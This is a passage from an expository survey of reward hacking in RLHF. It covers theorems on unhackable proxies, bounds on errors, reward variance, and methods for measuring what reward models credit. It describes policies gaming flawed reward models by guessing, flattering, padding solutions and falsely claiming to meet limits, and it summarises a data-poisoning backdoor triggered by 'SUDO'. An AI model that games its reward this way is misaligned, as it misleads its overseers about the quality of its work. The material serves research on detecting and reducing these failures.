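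Many agents in reinforcement learning choose each action from the current state alone and cannot commit to a strategy at the outset. The proof for them uses visit counts, which record how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. A policy's value is the sum of these counts weighted by the rewards, so all policies with the same value lie on a flat surface in the space of visit counts. The proxy and the true reward each have such a surface passing through a given policy. If the two surfaces differ, they cross, and some nearby point has a higher value under one reward and a lower value under the other. Because the set of policies contains an open set, that point belongs to a policy in the set, which makes the rewards hackable. If the rewards are unhackable, the two surfaces must therefore be the same, and linearity extends the agreement from this neighbourhood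 to the whole set.

For a language model that could adopt any distribution over responses, equivalence means that

$$r(x,y) = a\, r^*(x,y) + f(x), \qquad a > 0.$$

A scaled copy of true quality satisfies the trade-off condition for every possible change only if the multiplier $a$ is the same for every prompt. Suppose a reward model scores medical answers exactly right but doubles every difference in quality between poems. If half the prompts ask for poems and half ask medical questions, a policy whose poems improve by 1 while its medical answers get worse by 1.5 gains $(2 - 1.5)/2 = 0.25$ in average score but loses 0.25 in average quality. This can happen even if the reward model correctly ranks every pair of responses to the same prompt.

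The theorem can still apply when we ignore policies that a good training algorithm would never reach. Skalse and colleagues consider the policies that score within any fixed margin of the best score, and the policies that are nearly deterministic. Both sets contain open sets, so the theorem applies to them.

### What remains possible with finitely many policies

Useful unhackable proxies do exist when there are only finitely many policies to compare. Skalse and colleagues stated this for any finite set containing at least two policies with different visit counts, but *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) points out that the proof must also assume that the visit counts do not all lie on one line. Under that assumption, every reward has a non-trivial second reward that is unhackable with respect to it but not equivalent to it.

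The case of two policies shows why the correction matters, since any two points lie on a line. If one policy scores higher under the true reward, a proxy must either keep that order, which makes it equivalent, reverse it, which makes it hackable, or score the two equally, which makes it trivial. With three policies that are not on one line, a proxy can score two of them equally and the third differently. The proof gradually turns the true reward into its opposite and stops as soon as some strict preference has become a tie. The extra assumption guarantees that this can be done without the reward ever becoming trivial. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* treats the omission of this assumption as a minor oversight, and the main theorem stands.

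The difference between finite and open sets also appears in the case of facts and false claims. Suppose the proxy is $g - 1.9b$ and the policy gives one fixed response to one prompt, with at most fifty correct facts and ten false claims. To exploit the proxy, a change would have to add more than 1.9 but fewer than 2 correct facts for each false claim. No whole numbers of facts and false claims within these limits have a ratio in that range, so the proxy is unhackable. It is still not equivalent to the true reward, because adding two facts and one false claim raises the proxy by 0.1 but leaves the true reward unchanged.

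If the policy can randomise, it can accompany each false claim with two correct facts 95% of the time and one correct fact otherwise. On average it adds 1.95 correct facts per false claim. This raises the proxy by 0.05 and lowers the true reward by 0.05, a tiny loss that still counts under the definition.

The finite result also proves only that a safe proxy exists. To find that proxy by the method in the proof, a developer would already need to know the true reward.

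### When the reward leaves something out

The theorems so far establish that a loss is possible, but not how large it can be. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) give conditions under which the loss from a proxy that omits some of what people value has no limit.

In their model, the world has $L$ attributes, and a person always prefers more of each. A constraint limits which combinations are feasible, so raising one attribute leaves less room to raise the others. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. The proxy depends on only some of the attributes and increases with each of them. A machine then changes the world step by step until the proxy approaches its highest feasible value.

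If this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it further, use the freed room to raise an included attribute, and increase the proxy.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The best state has all four at 5, for a total of 20. If the proxy contains only revenue and engagement quality, and the lowest possible value of the others is zero, the system ends with the first two at about 7.1 each and the others at zero, for a total of 14.1. In their simulation, utility rises at first, levels off and then falls. The same eventually happens with any two of the attributes in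 the proxy.

The loss can be much worse if omitted attributes can fall further. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if an omitted attribute can fall low enough, optimising any incomplete proxy of this kind eventually pushes utility below any given level. This result holds exactly when, for each level of utility, the feasible states that reach it form a closed and bounded set. Informally, going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or worse. Diminishing returns can satisfy this condition. It is enough that the attributes contribute separately to utility and to the resource constraint, that the resources needed to raise each attribute by one unit stay above some positive minimum, and that the utility gained per unit of resources keeps shrinking towards zero.

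In a written response, the limited resource may be length or the reader's attention. Suppose a reward model gives the right credit for facts and clear explanations but none for safety warnings. None of these credits has the wrong sign, but in an answer of fixed length, each warning takes up space that could go to content that earns credit. Training will therefore tend to remove the warnings, even though the reward model never penalises them.

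The unlimited loss applies less well to warnings, because an answer can't have fewer than none. Removing them all does at most as much harm as they were worth. An agent that can delete files or spend money can do much more harm.

One remedy Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider is for the machine to keep every omitted attribute exactly where it started. If the proxy also values the other attributes correctly given those starting levels, each gain in the proxy is a gain in utility. But it is hard to hold constant a large set of attributes that nobody has listed.

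Another remedy is to keep changing the proxy so that it always contains the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of resources. Under smoothness and diminishing-returns assumptions, small steps then increase utility, but only if the machine never wastes resources. If it may destroy an omitted attribute for a negligible gain, the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. In RLHF, the closest equivalent is collecting new comparisons and retraining the reward model as the policy changes.

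### Why a low average error is not enough

Developers cannot copy the true reward exactly, so they try to make the reward model's average error small. They usually measure that average on responses like the starting model's, but training changes which responses the policy writes.

Suppose a reward model correctly gives every response a score of 1, except for one bad response that the starting model writes once in 10,000 samples. The bad response should score 0 but scores 2. The root-mean-square error over the starting model's samples is only 0.02. With a KL penalty of weight $\beta = 0.1$, scoring 1 point above the other responses multiplies the bad response's odds by about 22,000, so the policy that best satisfies the training objective writes it 69% of the time. The average proxy reward rises to 1.69, and the average true reward falls from almost 1 to 0.31.

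Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a limit on what any method can achieve when it has only samples from the starting model, their probabilities and an imperfect reward model. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the mean squared error of the scores over the starting model's responses. The limit also depends on coverage, which compares the starting model with some good policy that one would like to match:

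$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{good}}}\!\left[\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{good}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

$C$ is large when the good policy relies on responses that the starting model seldom writes. For every method there is a case in which the average true reward falls short of the good policy's by at least

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

With a root-mean-square error of 0.01, the shortfall is 0.01 when $C$ is 16 and 0.25 when $C$ is 10,000. A developer who knows only the average error therefore doesn't know how much the policy may lose, and that average is least informative about the rare responses that training is supposed to make common.

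Huang and colleagues show that, in best-of-n selection, the worst-case loss from picking overrated responses grows in proportion to $\sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}$, up to logarithmic factors. When they selected answers to school mathematics problems with a public reward model, accuracy first rose with $n$ and then declined.

More comparisons of the same kind may not help. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features and that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula. As the data grow, the standard fitting method then estimates the weights more and more accurately, as measured on the kinds of differences that occur in the data. But in some cases the policy that always picks the highest-scoring response stays at least 0.1 below the best possible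 average reward, however many comparisons the developer collects. Zhu and colleagues prove that a pessimistic version, which marks down responses that the data represent poorly, approaches the best average reward if the data cover the good responses well enough.

How serious this is depends partly on how success is measured. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that squared error is a poor measure for a reward model that learns only from comparisons. They instead measure its error by how often it disagrees with the true reward about which of two typical responses is better. They judge best-of-$n$ by its win rate, the share of comparisons it wins against a reference model. By that standard, best-of-$n$ is optimal when $n$ is well chosen, although too large an $n$ still leads to reward hacking.

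Sriraman and Block's result is reassuring for ordinary chat, where people judge models by which answer they prefer, but less so where some errors are far worse than others. A win rate gives the same weight to a loss caused by a clumsy phrase as to one caused by a dangerous dose. Sriraman and Block also show that a low rate of ranking errors does not guarantee a small drop in average true reward.

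### Whether training reaches the bad cases

One objection to these results is that they all concern the worst case. A proxy is hackable if one bad pair of policies exists anywhere, but a training run passes through relatively few policies and may never reach that pair. Skalse and colleagues largely agree, calling their definition "arguably too strict" and writing that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking". The definition also counts harmless cases, such as a policy with a low proxy reward and a very high true reward that training would never find. Their example is a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes.

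The main theorem does not literally apply to a particular language model. A network of fixed size cannot set the probability of every next word in every context independently, so the policies it can represent do not contain an open set. This offers limited reassurance, because the argument about facts and false claims requires only a policy that can vary the average amount of each kind of content.

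A better reason for optimism is that training follows the proxy's weights rather than a random direction. The proxy's weights $(1, -0.5)$ are 37 degrees from the true weights $(1, -2)$. A step along the proxy's weights adds one correct fact and removes half a false claim, which raises the true reward by 2. As long as the policy can make such changes, training on the flawed proxy improves its responses.

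The proxy can reward a harmful change when good and bad content come together. Suppose the policy has already removed its obvious errors and can add only claims it is unsure of. If a claim is correct with probability $p$, adding it changes the proxy by $p - 0.5(1-p)$ on average, which is positive when $p$ is above one third. The true reward changes by $p - 2(1-p)$ on average, which is positive only when $p$ is above two thirds. Between these thresholds, training on the proxy rewards guesses that lower the true reward on average. If the policy is right 60% of the time, five more claims add three correct facts and two false ones on average, which is the change from $(2, 0)$ to $(5, 2)$. Training doesn't have to explore many policies to find this, because making more guesses is a small change and each one raises the score on average.

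Skalse and colleagues cite a study in which Pan and colleagues deliberately built flawed proxies for a range of environments and observed reward hacking in five of nine settings. Writing in 2022, Skalse and colleagues also judged that developers had usually been able to avoid reward hacking in practice with some care.

Several researchers have replaced the all-or-nothing definition with a graded one. *STARC* (2023) defines a family of distances between reward functions that are zero exactly when the two rewards order all policies alike. A small distance guarantees a small loss in the worst case, and a large distance means that a large loss is possible. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the angle between the rewards. A developer who knows that the angle is below some limit can stop training before any true reward within that limit starts to fall, though this may give up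 some true reward that further training would have gained. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates a definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, under which a proxy that correlates with the true reward is hackable only if the policy that maximises it does worse than the starting policy. By that test, a policy that improves a great deal and then loses part of the gain has not hacked its reward.

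The strict theorems are therefore a poor guide to how often training goes wrong. They do show that, unless a reward model is an exact scaled copy of the true reward, inspecting it alone cannot establish that every increase in its score is safe. A developer also has to know which changes the policy can make and how those changes affect the quality of its responses.

### When a correct reward teaches slowly

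Even an exact copy of the true reward can be a poor choice for training. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study reward variance, which measures how far apart the scores of the policy's own responses are:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big].$$

If the policy's likely responses all get nearly the same score, training gives only a weak signal about which to favour. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the variance of these scores. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times as long. The bound applies to the true reward as well as the proxy, however accurately the reward model ranks responses. It assumes exact gradients and very small steps.

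Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so a reward model can rank every response correctly but give nearly equal scores to the ones the policy actually writes, which leaves little variance. In a simplified setting where the policy can adjust each response's probability separately, Razin and colleagues prove that training with such a model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that gets nearly every comparison wrong but gives a very high score to one good response.

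In their main experiment, they trained a language model of 2.8 billion parameters, using a strong public reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. They trained five proxy reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from an existing dataset. They also made a perfectly accurate proxy with low variance by compressing the true scores without changing their order. They put all the rewards on a common scale, so the differences in variance do not come from differences in units.

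| Reward used for training | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy trained only on the dataset | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed copy of the true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the compressed copy raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate proxies did. The compressed copy fails the trade-off condition because it shrinks some differences more than others. The true reward meets all four conditions by definition, yet training on a proxy worked better than training on the true reward for the first couple of passes through the data. With longer training, the proxies lost this advantage, and the true reward could decline through reward hacking.

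Across these runs, the increase in true reward after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The second correlation is negative partly because an accurate reward with little variance was deliberately included, so it is not evidence that accuracy is harmful. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the increase best, with a correlation of 0.94.

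Variance also depends on the policy, so the same reward model can give clearly different scores to one policy's responses and nearly identical scores to another's. Razin and colleagues tested four public reward models on several starting policies and found that the best reward model differed between policies. One reward model had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest increases in its own score, but because it was inaccurate, it did not produce the largest gains in true reward.

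## Measuring which content a reward model credits

A reward model gives a score to any text, so a developer can measure credit by changing a response, scoring it again and subtracting one score from the other, but it is hard to change only one thing. Researchers have rewritten responses, compared large numbers of labelled ones, scored every word in a vocabulary and examined the network's activations. These methods can give different results for the same reward model because each holds different things fixed.

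### Rewriting an answer and rewriting it back

The quickest way to estimate how much credit a reward model gives to length is to sort existing responses into long and short ones and subtract the short ones' average score from the long ones'. But the difference also includes the effects of any other features that tend to vary with length. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example for sentiment, a dataset in which the most negative responses also have more typos. A reward model that penalized typos would then score positive responses higher on average even if it ignored sentiment.

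A language model can instead rewrite each response to change the attribute, but it usually changes other things too. GPT-4o, for instance, corrects typos whether or not anyone asks it to. RATE, the Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator, deals with this by rewriting twice. Write $\mathrm{Re}(y,1)$ for a rewrite of $y$ that has the attribute and $\mathrm{Re}(y,0)$ for one that lacks it. For a response that has the attribute to begin with, the estimates from one rewrite and from two are

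$$\delta_{\text{single}} = r(x,y) - r\big(x,\mathrm{Re}(y,0)\big), \qquad \delta_{\text{double}} = r\big(x,\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - r\big(x,\mathrm{Re}(y,0)\big).$$

For a response that lacks the attribute, the double estimate is $r(x,\mathrm{Re}(y,1)) - r(x,\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,1),0))$. RATE averages these differences over the dataset. Both texts come from the rewriter, so any tidying it does affects both rewards and cancels in the difference.

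Reber and colleagues tested single and double rewrites on a feature that should not affect the score, whether a film review begins with a vowel. They added typos to the reviews that did and left the others alone. One review with typos in 30% of its words scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, also fixing the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. A second rewrite made it begin with a vowel again and left the score at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite therefore gives an effect of −2.0 for beginning with a vowel, all of it due to typos, and comparing the two rewrites gives 0. Across the dataset, the error of the single-rewrite estimate grew with the share of misspelt words, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

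One test for length used a sentiment classifier in place of a reward model, since the classifier's output should hardly depend on length. It used film reviews, resampled so that length and positive sentiment became increasingly correlated. The estimate from a simple comparison of averages changed with the correlation. The single-rewriting and double-rewriting estimates both stayed close to zero, but only the single-rewriting estimate drifted downwards as the correlation grew.

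The paper also prints some randomly chosen responses with their scores from ArmoRM, a public reward model. They are too few to estimate an effect, but they show how the two estimates come apart:

| Attribute | Responses | Average effect, one rewrite | Average effect, two rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater length | 8 | +0.019 | +0.002 |
| Positive sentiment | 10 | +0.016 | +0.020 |

One of the eight is a short, carelessly typed answer about the history of shooting games, which scored 0.117. The longer rewrite scored 0.155, and GPT-4o's shortened version of that rewrite scored 0.147. The shortened version kept about four fifths of the gain, so most of the gain came from tidier prose.

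The second rewrite can reveal an effect of sentiment that the first one misses. One reply called bouillabaisse a great example of a seafood soup but was labeled "negative", presumably by mistake. Rewriting it to be positive barely changed the score. Rewriting that version to be negative, with the soup now called "disappointing", halved the score from 0.102 to 0.051.

A second rewrite can't cancel every error. In another of the ten, GPT-4o made a reply about a criminal justice degree negative by changing what the degree "is able to" do into what it is "unable to" do, and the score fell from 0.107 to 0.039. The first rewrite reversed a factual claim along with the tone, and the second restored the claim. The double estimate therefore attributes the fall to sentiment, though it may be due to accuracy.

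This breaks the first of the two assumptions under which Reber and colleagues prove that RATE is right on average, which is that the rewriter's side effects do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. The second is that side effects add the same amount to the score whether or not the response has the attribute. The painkiller answer from earlier breaks this assumption if the rewriter always adds headings and a reassuring tone. Suppose a developer starts with the plain correct answer, which scores 1.0, and has the rewriter insert the false claim about doubling the dose. The result scores 1.9. The rewriter then removes the claim, leaving a polished correct answer that scores 1.6. The single estimate of the credit for the false claim is +0.9 and the double estimate is +0.3. But the developer wanted to measure the claim's credit in the plain answer, which is −0.8. RATE removed the bonus for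 polish but measured the claim in polished text, where its credit has the opposite sign.

Reber and colleagues also compared several leading reward models on standard datasets. The simple comparison of averages gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. They suggest that the well-known bias towards long answers may be mainly an artefact of simple comparisons. One of the models was designed to remove several biases, including length bias, from an earlier model. The improvement was smaller by RATE's measure than it first appeared, and the new model may have begun to penalise complexity. The result on length applies to the way GPT-4o lengthens an answer when told to change nothing else. A policy in training can lengthen its answers in other ways, which a reward model may credit differently.

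### Regressing scores on labelled features

Rewriting takes one attribute at a time. Regression estimates many at once from responses that already exist. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, applied it to a dataset of 160,800 pairs that the AI company Anthropic had collected to make models helpful and harmless. They had GPT-4 Turbo label each response for 19 features. Two were target features, which the developers meant the reward model to learn: helpfulness and harmlessness. The other 17 were what they call spoiler features, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, which a reward model may pick up by accident. They then fitted

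$$r(x,y) = \alpha_x + \sum_k \beta_k\, z_k(x,y) + \text{error},$$

where $z_k$ is 1 if the response has feature $k$ and 0 otherwise. The term $\alpha_x$ absorbs whatever is common to all responses to a prompt, including the undetermined constant $f(x)$. Each $\beta_k$ estimates the credit for one feature while the other labelled features stay fixed.

They compared a small open reward model before and after training on these pairs. The coefficient for harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09, and the coefficient for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. After training, the model's scores ranged from about −8.5 to 6.2. Training moved credit towards the targets, but the model still gave some credit to style.

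Although the later model had trained on that dataset, it still scored the rejected response higher in 26% of the pairs. In 8% of all pairs, the earlier model agreed with the human choice and the later one did not. Mistakes in the human choices may explain some of the disagreement. Where GPT-4 Turbo's labels favoured one response, they matched the human choice in 86% of the pairs where both models agreed with it, but in only 34% of the pairs where neither did. Revel and colleagues also found more disagreement where the rejected response was eloquent or harmless, or where the chosen one was manipulative or sexually explicit.

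The people may still have been right and the reward model wrong. Two language models can share a bias, and Revel and colleagues warn that using one to assess another risks circularity. Some of the labels also changed when a different model supplied them.

To check the effect of style, the researchers had a language model rewrite 1% of the pairs in a different tone and kept those whose helpfulness and harmlessness labels did not change. Agreement with the human choices fell from 74% to 71%. Of the features they tracked, only sentiment had a significant effect. The odds of a new disagreement rose by 13% when the chosen response became less positive and by 12% when the rejected response became more positive.

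A regression can separate only the features that someone has listed. If harmless responses also tend to be shorter and nobody has labelled length, the coefficient for harmlessness includes the credit for brevity. Because each feature has a single coefficient, the regression treats its credit as the same wherever it appears.

### Scoring every one-word answer

Researchers can search a reward model's whole vocabulary without a list of features. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten open reward models to score answers to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They tried every token (a word or word fragment that the model can read) as an answer, which meant about 128,000 answers for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma.

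Two reward models from the same developer scored words very differently. One put "love", "wonder" and "hope" near the top and slurs and words for violence at the bottom. The other gave high scores to "freedom" and "opportunity" and its lowest scores mostly to fragments of computer code. Both also put some ordinary words for minority groups near the bottom, alongside words for murderers in the first model and broken code in the second.

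Christian and colleagues compared the models with people using 1.8 million choices by 12,515 visitors to a website that asks them to choose between two things, people or concepts taken from Wikipedia. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.29 between a reward model and the visitors, and 0.55 between two reward models. Ignoring ties, a model and the visitors put about 65% of pairs in the same order, and two models about 78%. One of the widest gaps was for "Black people", which the visitors ranked around 200th and the models, on average, around 6,600th. The visitors are not a representative sample, but that would hardly explain a gap this large.

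Many of the models also gave common words higher scores. Christian and colleagues regressed the scores on word frequency while holding sentiment fixed. Frequent words scored significantly higher in two of the ten models when the question asked for the best thing ever, in five when it asked for the greatest and in eight when it asked for the worst. A word's frequency has no bearing on whether it is a good answer, so this is a failure of indifference. Christian and colleagues suspect that the bias comes from the language models that developers turn into reward models, because language models learn to predict common words.

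Changing "best" to "worst" also tests whether credit follows the prompt. It generally did, and negative words earned the higher scores when the question asked for the worst thing. But many tokens scored low on both questions, and a few scored high on both, including evasions such as "depends" and "impossible". A policy could therefore get a fair score on either question with a noncommittal answer.

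The search covers every token in a vocabulary but very few of the contexts in which a policy would use them, since policies rarely answer in one word. For longer answers, Christian and colleagues used an algorithm that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise the score. For a prompt asking for the best thing ever, the algorithm produced an ungrammatical string that mentioned authentic love and ended with "Cheers friend!" Such strings show that text very unlike normal writing can score highly. A policy under a KL penalty may never produce them, because the starting model almost never writes anything similar.

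### Looking inside the network

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to reconstruct another network's activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. People can often tell what a feature responds to by reading the texts that activate it. A developer can then remove the feature from the activations and see how the reward model's score changes, without rewriting the response.

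*Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2024 blog post, applies this method to a reward model of about 7 billion parameters trained on Anthropic's comparisons. Using the 2,000 pairs with the largest gaps in score, the author approximated which 300 of the 32,000 features in a layer seemed to matter most, then removed these one by one. One feature responded to the phrase "I don't know", and removing it raised the score of one response from 4.79 to 6.02. Other features lowered the score for parts of web addresses, so an answer with an invented link scored lower than an irrelevant fact about Paris. One group of features that raised the score responded to an exchange of thanks. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France increased its score, and so did telling users that they were right and the model was wrong.

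That last result shows that the reward model credits flattery itself, since the rest of the answer was unchanged. But removing the matching features never accounted for the whole difference in score, and features for famous people and films led to no edit that worked. A reader of the post asked whether the tool was needed, since developers already find such quirks by reading high-scoring responses and editing them. The author replied that features help isolate an effect, because someone who shortens an answer may also delete a full stop, and the features would show the second change. One commenter guessed that the model was too weak, and would have been surprised to find the same faults in a reward model for ChatGPT.

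### How often a preference flips

The methods described so far estimate how much a reward model credits a feature. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* instead measures how often an edit that should not matter reverses a correct choice. A pair counts as unstable if at least one such edit reverses the choice.

The study uses three kinds of edit. The first is paraphrase. The gradient of the reward model's score shows which words influence the score most, and GPT-4o rewrites the five most influential places in each response without changing the meaning. The procedure repeats with a new gradient, up to 15 times, until the preference flips. The second kind appends a warning to the better response, for example that the answer may be harmful, and an endorsement to the worse one. It tries five matched pairs of phrases and succeeds if any pair flips the preference. In the third, an attacker corrupts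 some of the training comparisons so that a trigger word in the prompt, here "SUDO", reverses the reward model's preferences.

The study tested four reward models on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The flip rates count only the pairs that the reward model got right before the edit:

| Reward model | Harmlessness: accuracy before | Flipped by paraphrase | Flipped by phrases | TruthfulQA: accuracy before | Flipped by paraphrase | Flipped by phrases |
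|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 8B | 61.9% | 41.0% | 36.0% | 28.4% | 63.1% | 85.0% |
| Skywork, 4B | 63.8% | 37.8% | 33.1% | 28.4% | 64.1% | 71.9% |
| Beaver, 7B | 53.0% | 53.2% | 76.0% | 14.4% | 60.0% | 99.4% |
| Poisoned, 7B | 73.9% | 30.7% | 26.6% | 63.6% | 27.7% | 23.9% |

An attacker had poisoned 10% of the last model's training examples, and the trigger applies only to that model. It flipped 92.5% of the model's correct choices on harmlessness and 96.9% on TruthfulQA. The poisoned model was also the most accurate of the four and the most resistant to the other two edits, so a developer who tested only paraphrases and phrases would have chosen it.

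These rates come from a search for failures, so an edit picked at random would flip far fewer pairs. Many of the correct choices were also fragile before any edit. Beaver was right on only 14.4% of the TruthfulQA pairs, and those few correct choices may well have rested on small differences in score. Some edits probably changed people's preferences too. In one example, a calm suggestion that the user drinks to cope with stress became "Wow, it seems like alcohol is your go-to for unwinding". Some people would like that reply less, and the reward model may have reacted to the tone. Even allowing generously for such cases, the rates are high for reward models that developers might use in training.

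The study also tried to detect the flips from the network's activations. It averaged middle-layer activations over each response and trained a small classifier on the difference between the two responses in a pair. For paraphrases of the harmlessness pairs, the classifier did little better than guessing with raw activations, at 51% to 56% accuracy, but reached 92% to 95% with features from a sparse autoencoder. For triggers, accuracy was 54% with raw activations and 93% with features. Appended phrases were easier, at 69% to 79% with raw activations and 94% to 98% with features.

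Part of that success came from recognising the particular edits. For the larger Skywork model, accuracy fell from 93.9% to 83.1% when the appended phrases were new, and from 94.6% to 72.5% when Claude wrote the paraphrases in place of GPT-4o. A policy in training would produce wording of its own, which might resemble neither. (The study goes on to use the same features for repair.)

### Whether the prompt matters

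How good a response is depends on the prompt, so the credit a reward model gives it should too. Dou, Chen and colleagues (2025) present evidence in *Lost in the Context* that this credit depends too little on the prompt. They trained a reward model on Anthropic's comparisons, then deleted increasing amounts of the context (the earlier conversation and the latest question), starting from the beginning. Accuracy was 72.0% with the full context, 71.9% with half of it deleted, 68.5% with 90% deleted and 61.8% with 97% deleted.

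The reward model could evidently pick the better response in most pairs even with most of what the user had said deleted. This is partly because the deletion spares the end of the conversation, and Dou and colleagues found that the passages needed to judge a response tend to be there. The drop of almost seven points between 90% and 97% deletion suggests that the last few words did matter. The better response is also often recognisable without the question, for example when the other response is rude. A reward model that had learnt to recognise good answers in general would get most such comparisons right, but would fail on a fluent answer to the wrong question.

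They tested that case directly by altering a prompt so that a good response no longer suited it. In the example they illustrate, the score went from 2.87 to 2.95. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the undetermined amount $f(x)$ could hide a real fall. A sound test needs a second response. Let $y_1$ suit prompt $x$ and $y_2$ suit prompt $x'$. The quantity

$$\big[r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big] - \big[r(x',y_1) - r(x',y_2)\big]$$

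contains neither $f(x)$ nor $f(x')$. It should be clearly positive, and a value near zero would mean that the reward model ignores the difference between the prompts. The "best" and "worst" questions of Christian and colleagues come close to this design, because they compare many answers under each question. There the reward models did take notice, though with a prompt of a few words and little else to go on.

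### Benchmarks of style and substance

Public benchmarks have also moved from pairs that differ in many ways towards pairs in which style and substance conflict. RM-Bench tests whether a reward model detects a small error when the worse answer is better presented. RewardBench 2 covers factuality, focus, precise instructions, mathematics, safety and ties. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* reports that the larger Skywork model scored 87.0% overall, with 98.0% on focus and 61.2% on precise instructions. The same model reversed 41% of its correct harmlessness choices after paraphrasing, so a high score on fixed pairs does not show that a model's choices are stable when the wording changes.

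When a judge writes out its reasons, a test can examine those too. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) took comparisons in which experts had explained their choices and broke each explanation into separate points. They counted how many of those points a judge also gave, matching each of its reasons to at most one of the experts'. In one case, the user wanted advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The experts preferred the second of two sets because the first left out the product's name, added hashtags and broke the limit. They also faulted the second for dropping the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the second set too, but o3 gave three of the experts' four points and o3-mini gave none. Instead, o3-mini praised the emojis and the heading that described the ads as under 100 characters, without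 checking whether they were.

A policy trained against o3-mini could learn to say that it had kept to the limit. o3 and o3-mini agreed with the experts' choices about equally often, but o3-mini recovered almost 50% fewer of the experts' reasons. The best of the 19 models tested recovered only about 40%. The measure depends on written reasons reflecting what determined the verdict. They may not do so for judges, or for people, since Wu's participants readily justified choices they had not made. Adding an emoji or a false claim about length to a response and scoring the pair again would settle whether they do in any one case. By 2026, judges did well on RM-Bench. One that Wang and colleagues trained to match both the experts' choices and their reasons scored 87.1%.

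Some reward models score each step of a solution instead of the whole. Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, tested five of these on 4,687 solutions to mathematical problems, using three edits that leave the answer as correct as it was: adding steps that repeat earlier ones, reordering steps that do not depend on each other, and inserting words such as "clearly". The effect of the first follows from arithmetic if the model averages its scores over the steps. Adding $m$ steps with average score $\bar r_{\text{new}}$ to $k$ steps with average $\bar r$ changes the total by

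$$\frac{m}{k+m}\,\big(\bar r_{\text{new}} - \bar r\big).$$

Repetition raises a solution's average score whenever the repeated steps score above that average, as a plain restatement of something correct easily can. If four steps average 0.6, adding two restatements that score 0.9 each raises the solution's score from 0.6 to 0.7.

Shihab and colleagues separate two kinds of damage an edit can do: raising scores and weakening the correlation between score and correctness. Extra steps raised Qwen2.5-Math-PRM's score by more than a tenth in 47.6% of solutions. Reordering did the most harm to Math-Shepherd, whose correlation with correctness fell by 0.15 from 0.38. If an edit raised every score equally, the correlation would not change, and a benchmark that measured only correlation would not detect the problem. Training would still reward a policy for padding its solutions, because the padded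 solution would score higher than the plain one.

### How comparison data produce the errors

Many of these faults can be traced to the comparisons. A reader of the 2024 post on sparse autoencoders counted two strings in Anthropic's data. "https://" appeared only in the preferred response in 199 pairs and only in the rejected one in 940. For "I don't know" the counts were 165 and 230. A calibrated reward model with no other information would give "https://" a credit of $\log(199/940) = -1.55$ and "I don't know" a credit of $\log(165/230) = -0.33$. The raters may have had good reasons, since language models often invent links and "I don't know" is a poor answer to an easy question. But the reward model receives only the raters' choices, so it can learn to penalise links in general. A policy trained on it would then lose score for a correct and useful link.

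Christian and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the low scores of words for minority groups. Comparisons collected to make models harmless contain many hateful responses that name the groups they attack, and raters reject these responses. Neutral or positive mentions of the groups are rarer, so the reward model attached part of the penalty to their names, even though the raters did what the developers wanted. Christian and colleagues also point out that raters choose the better response and never the worse one, which may leave reward models less sensitive to differences among bad answers. Consistent with this, reward models agreed with people more about the top hundred items on the Wikipedia list (τ of 0.19) than about the bottom hundred (τ of 0.08).

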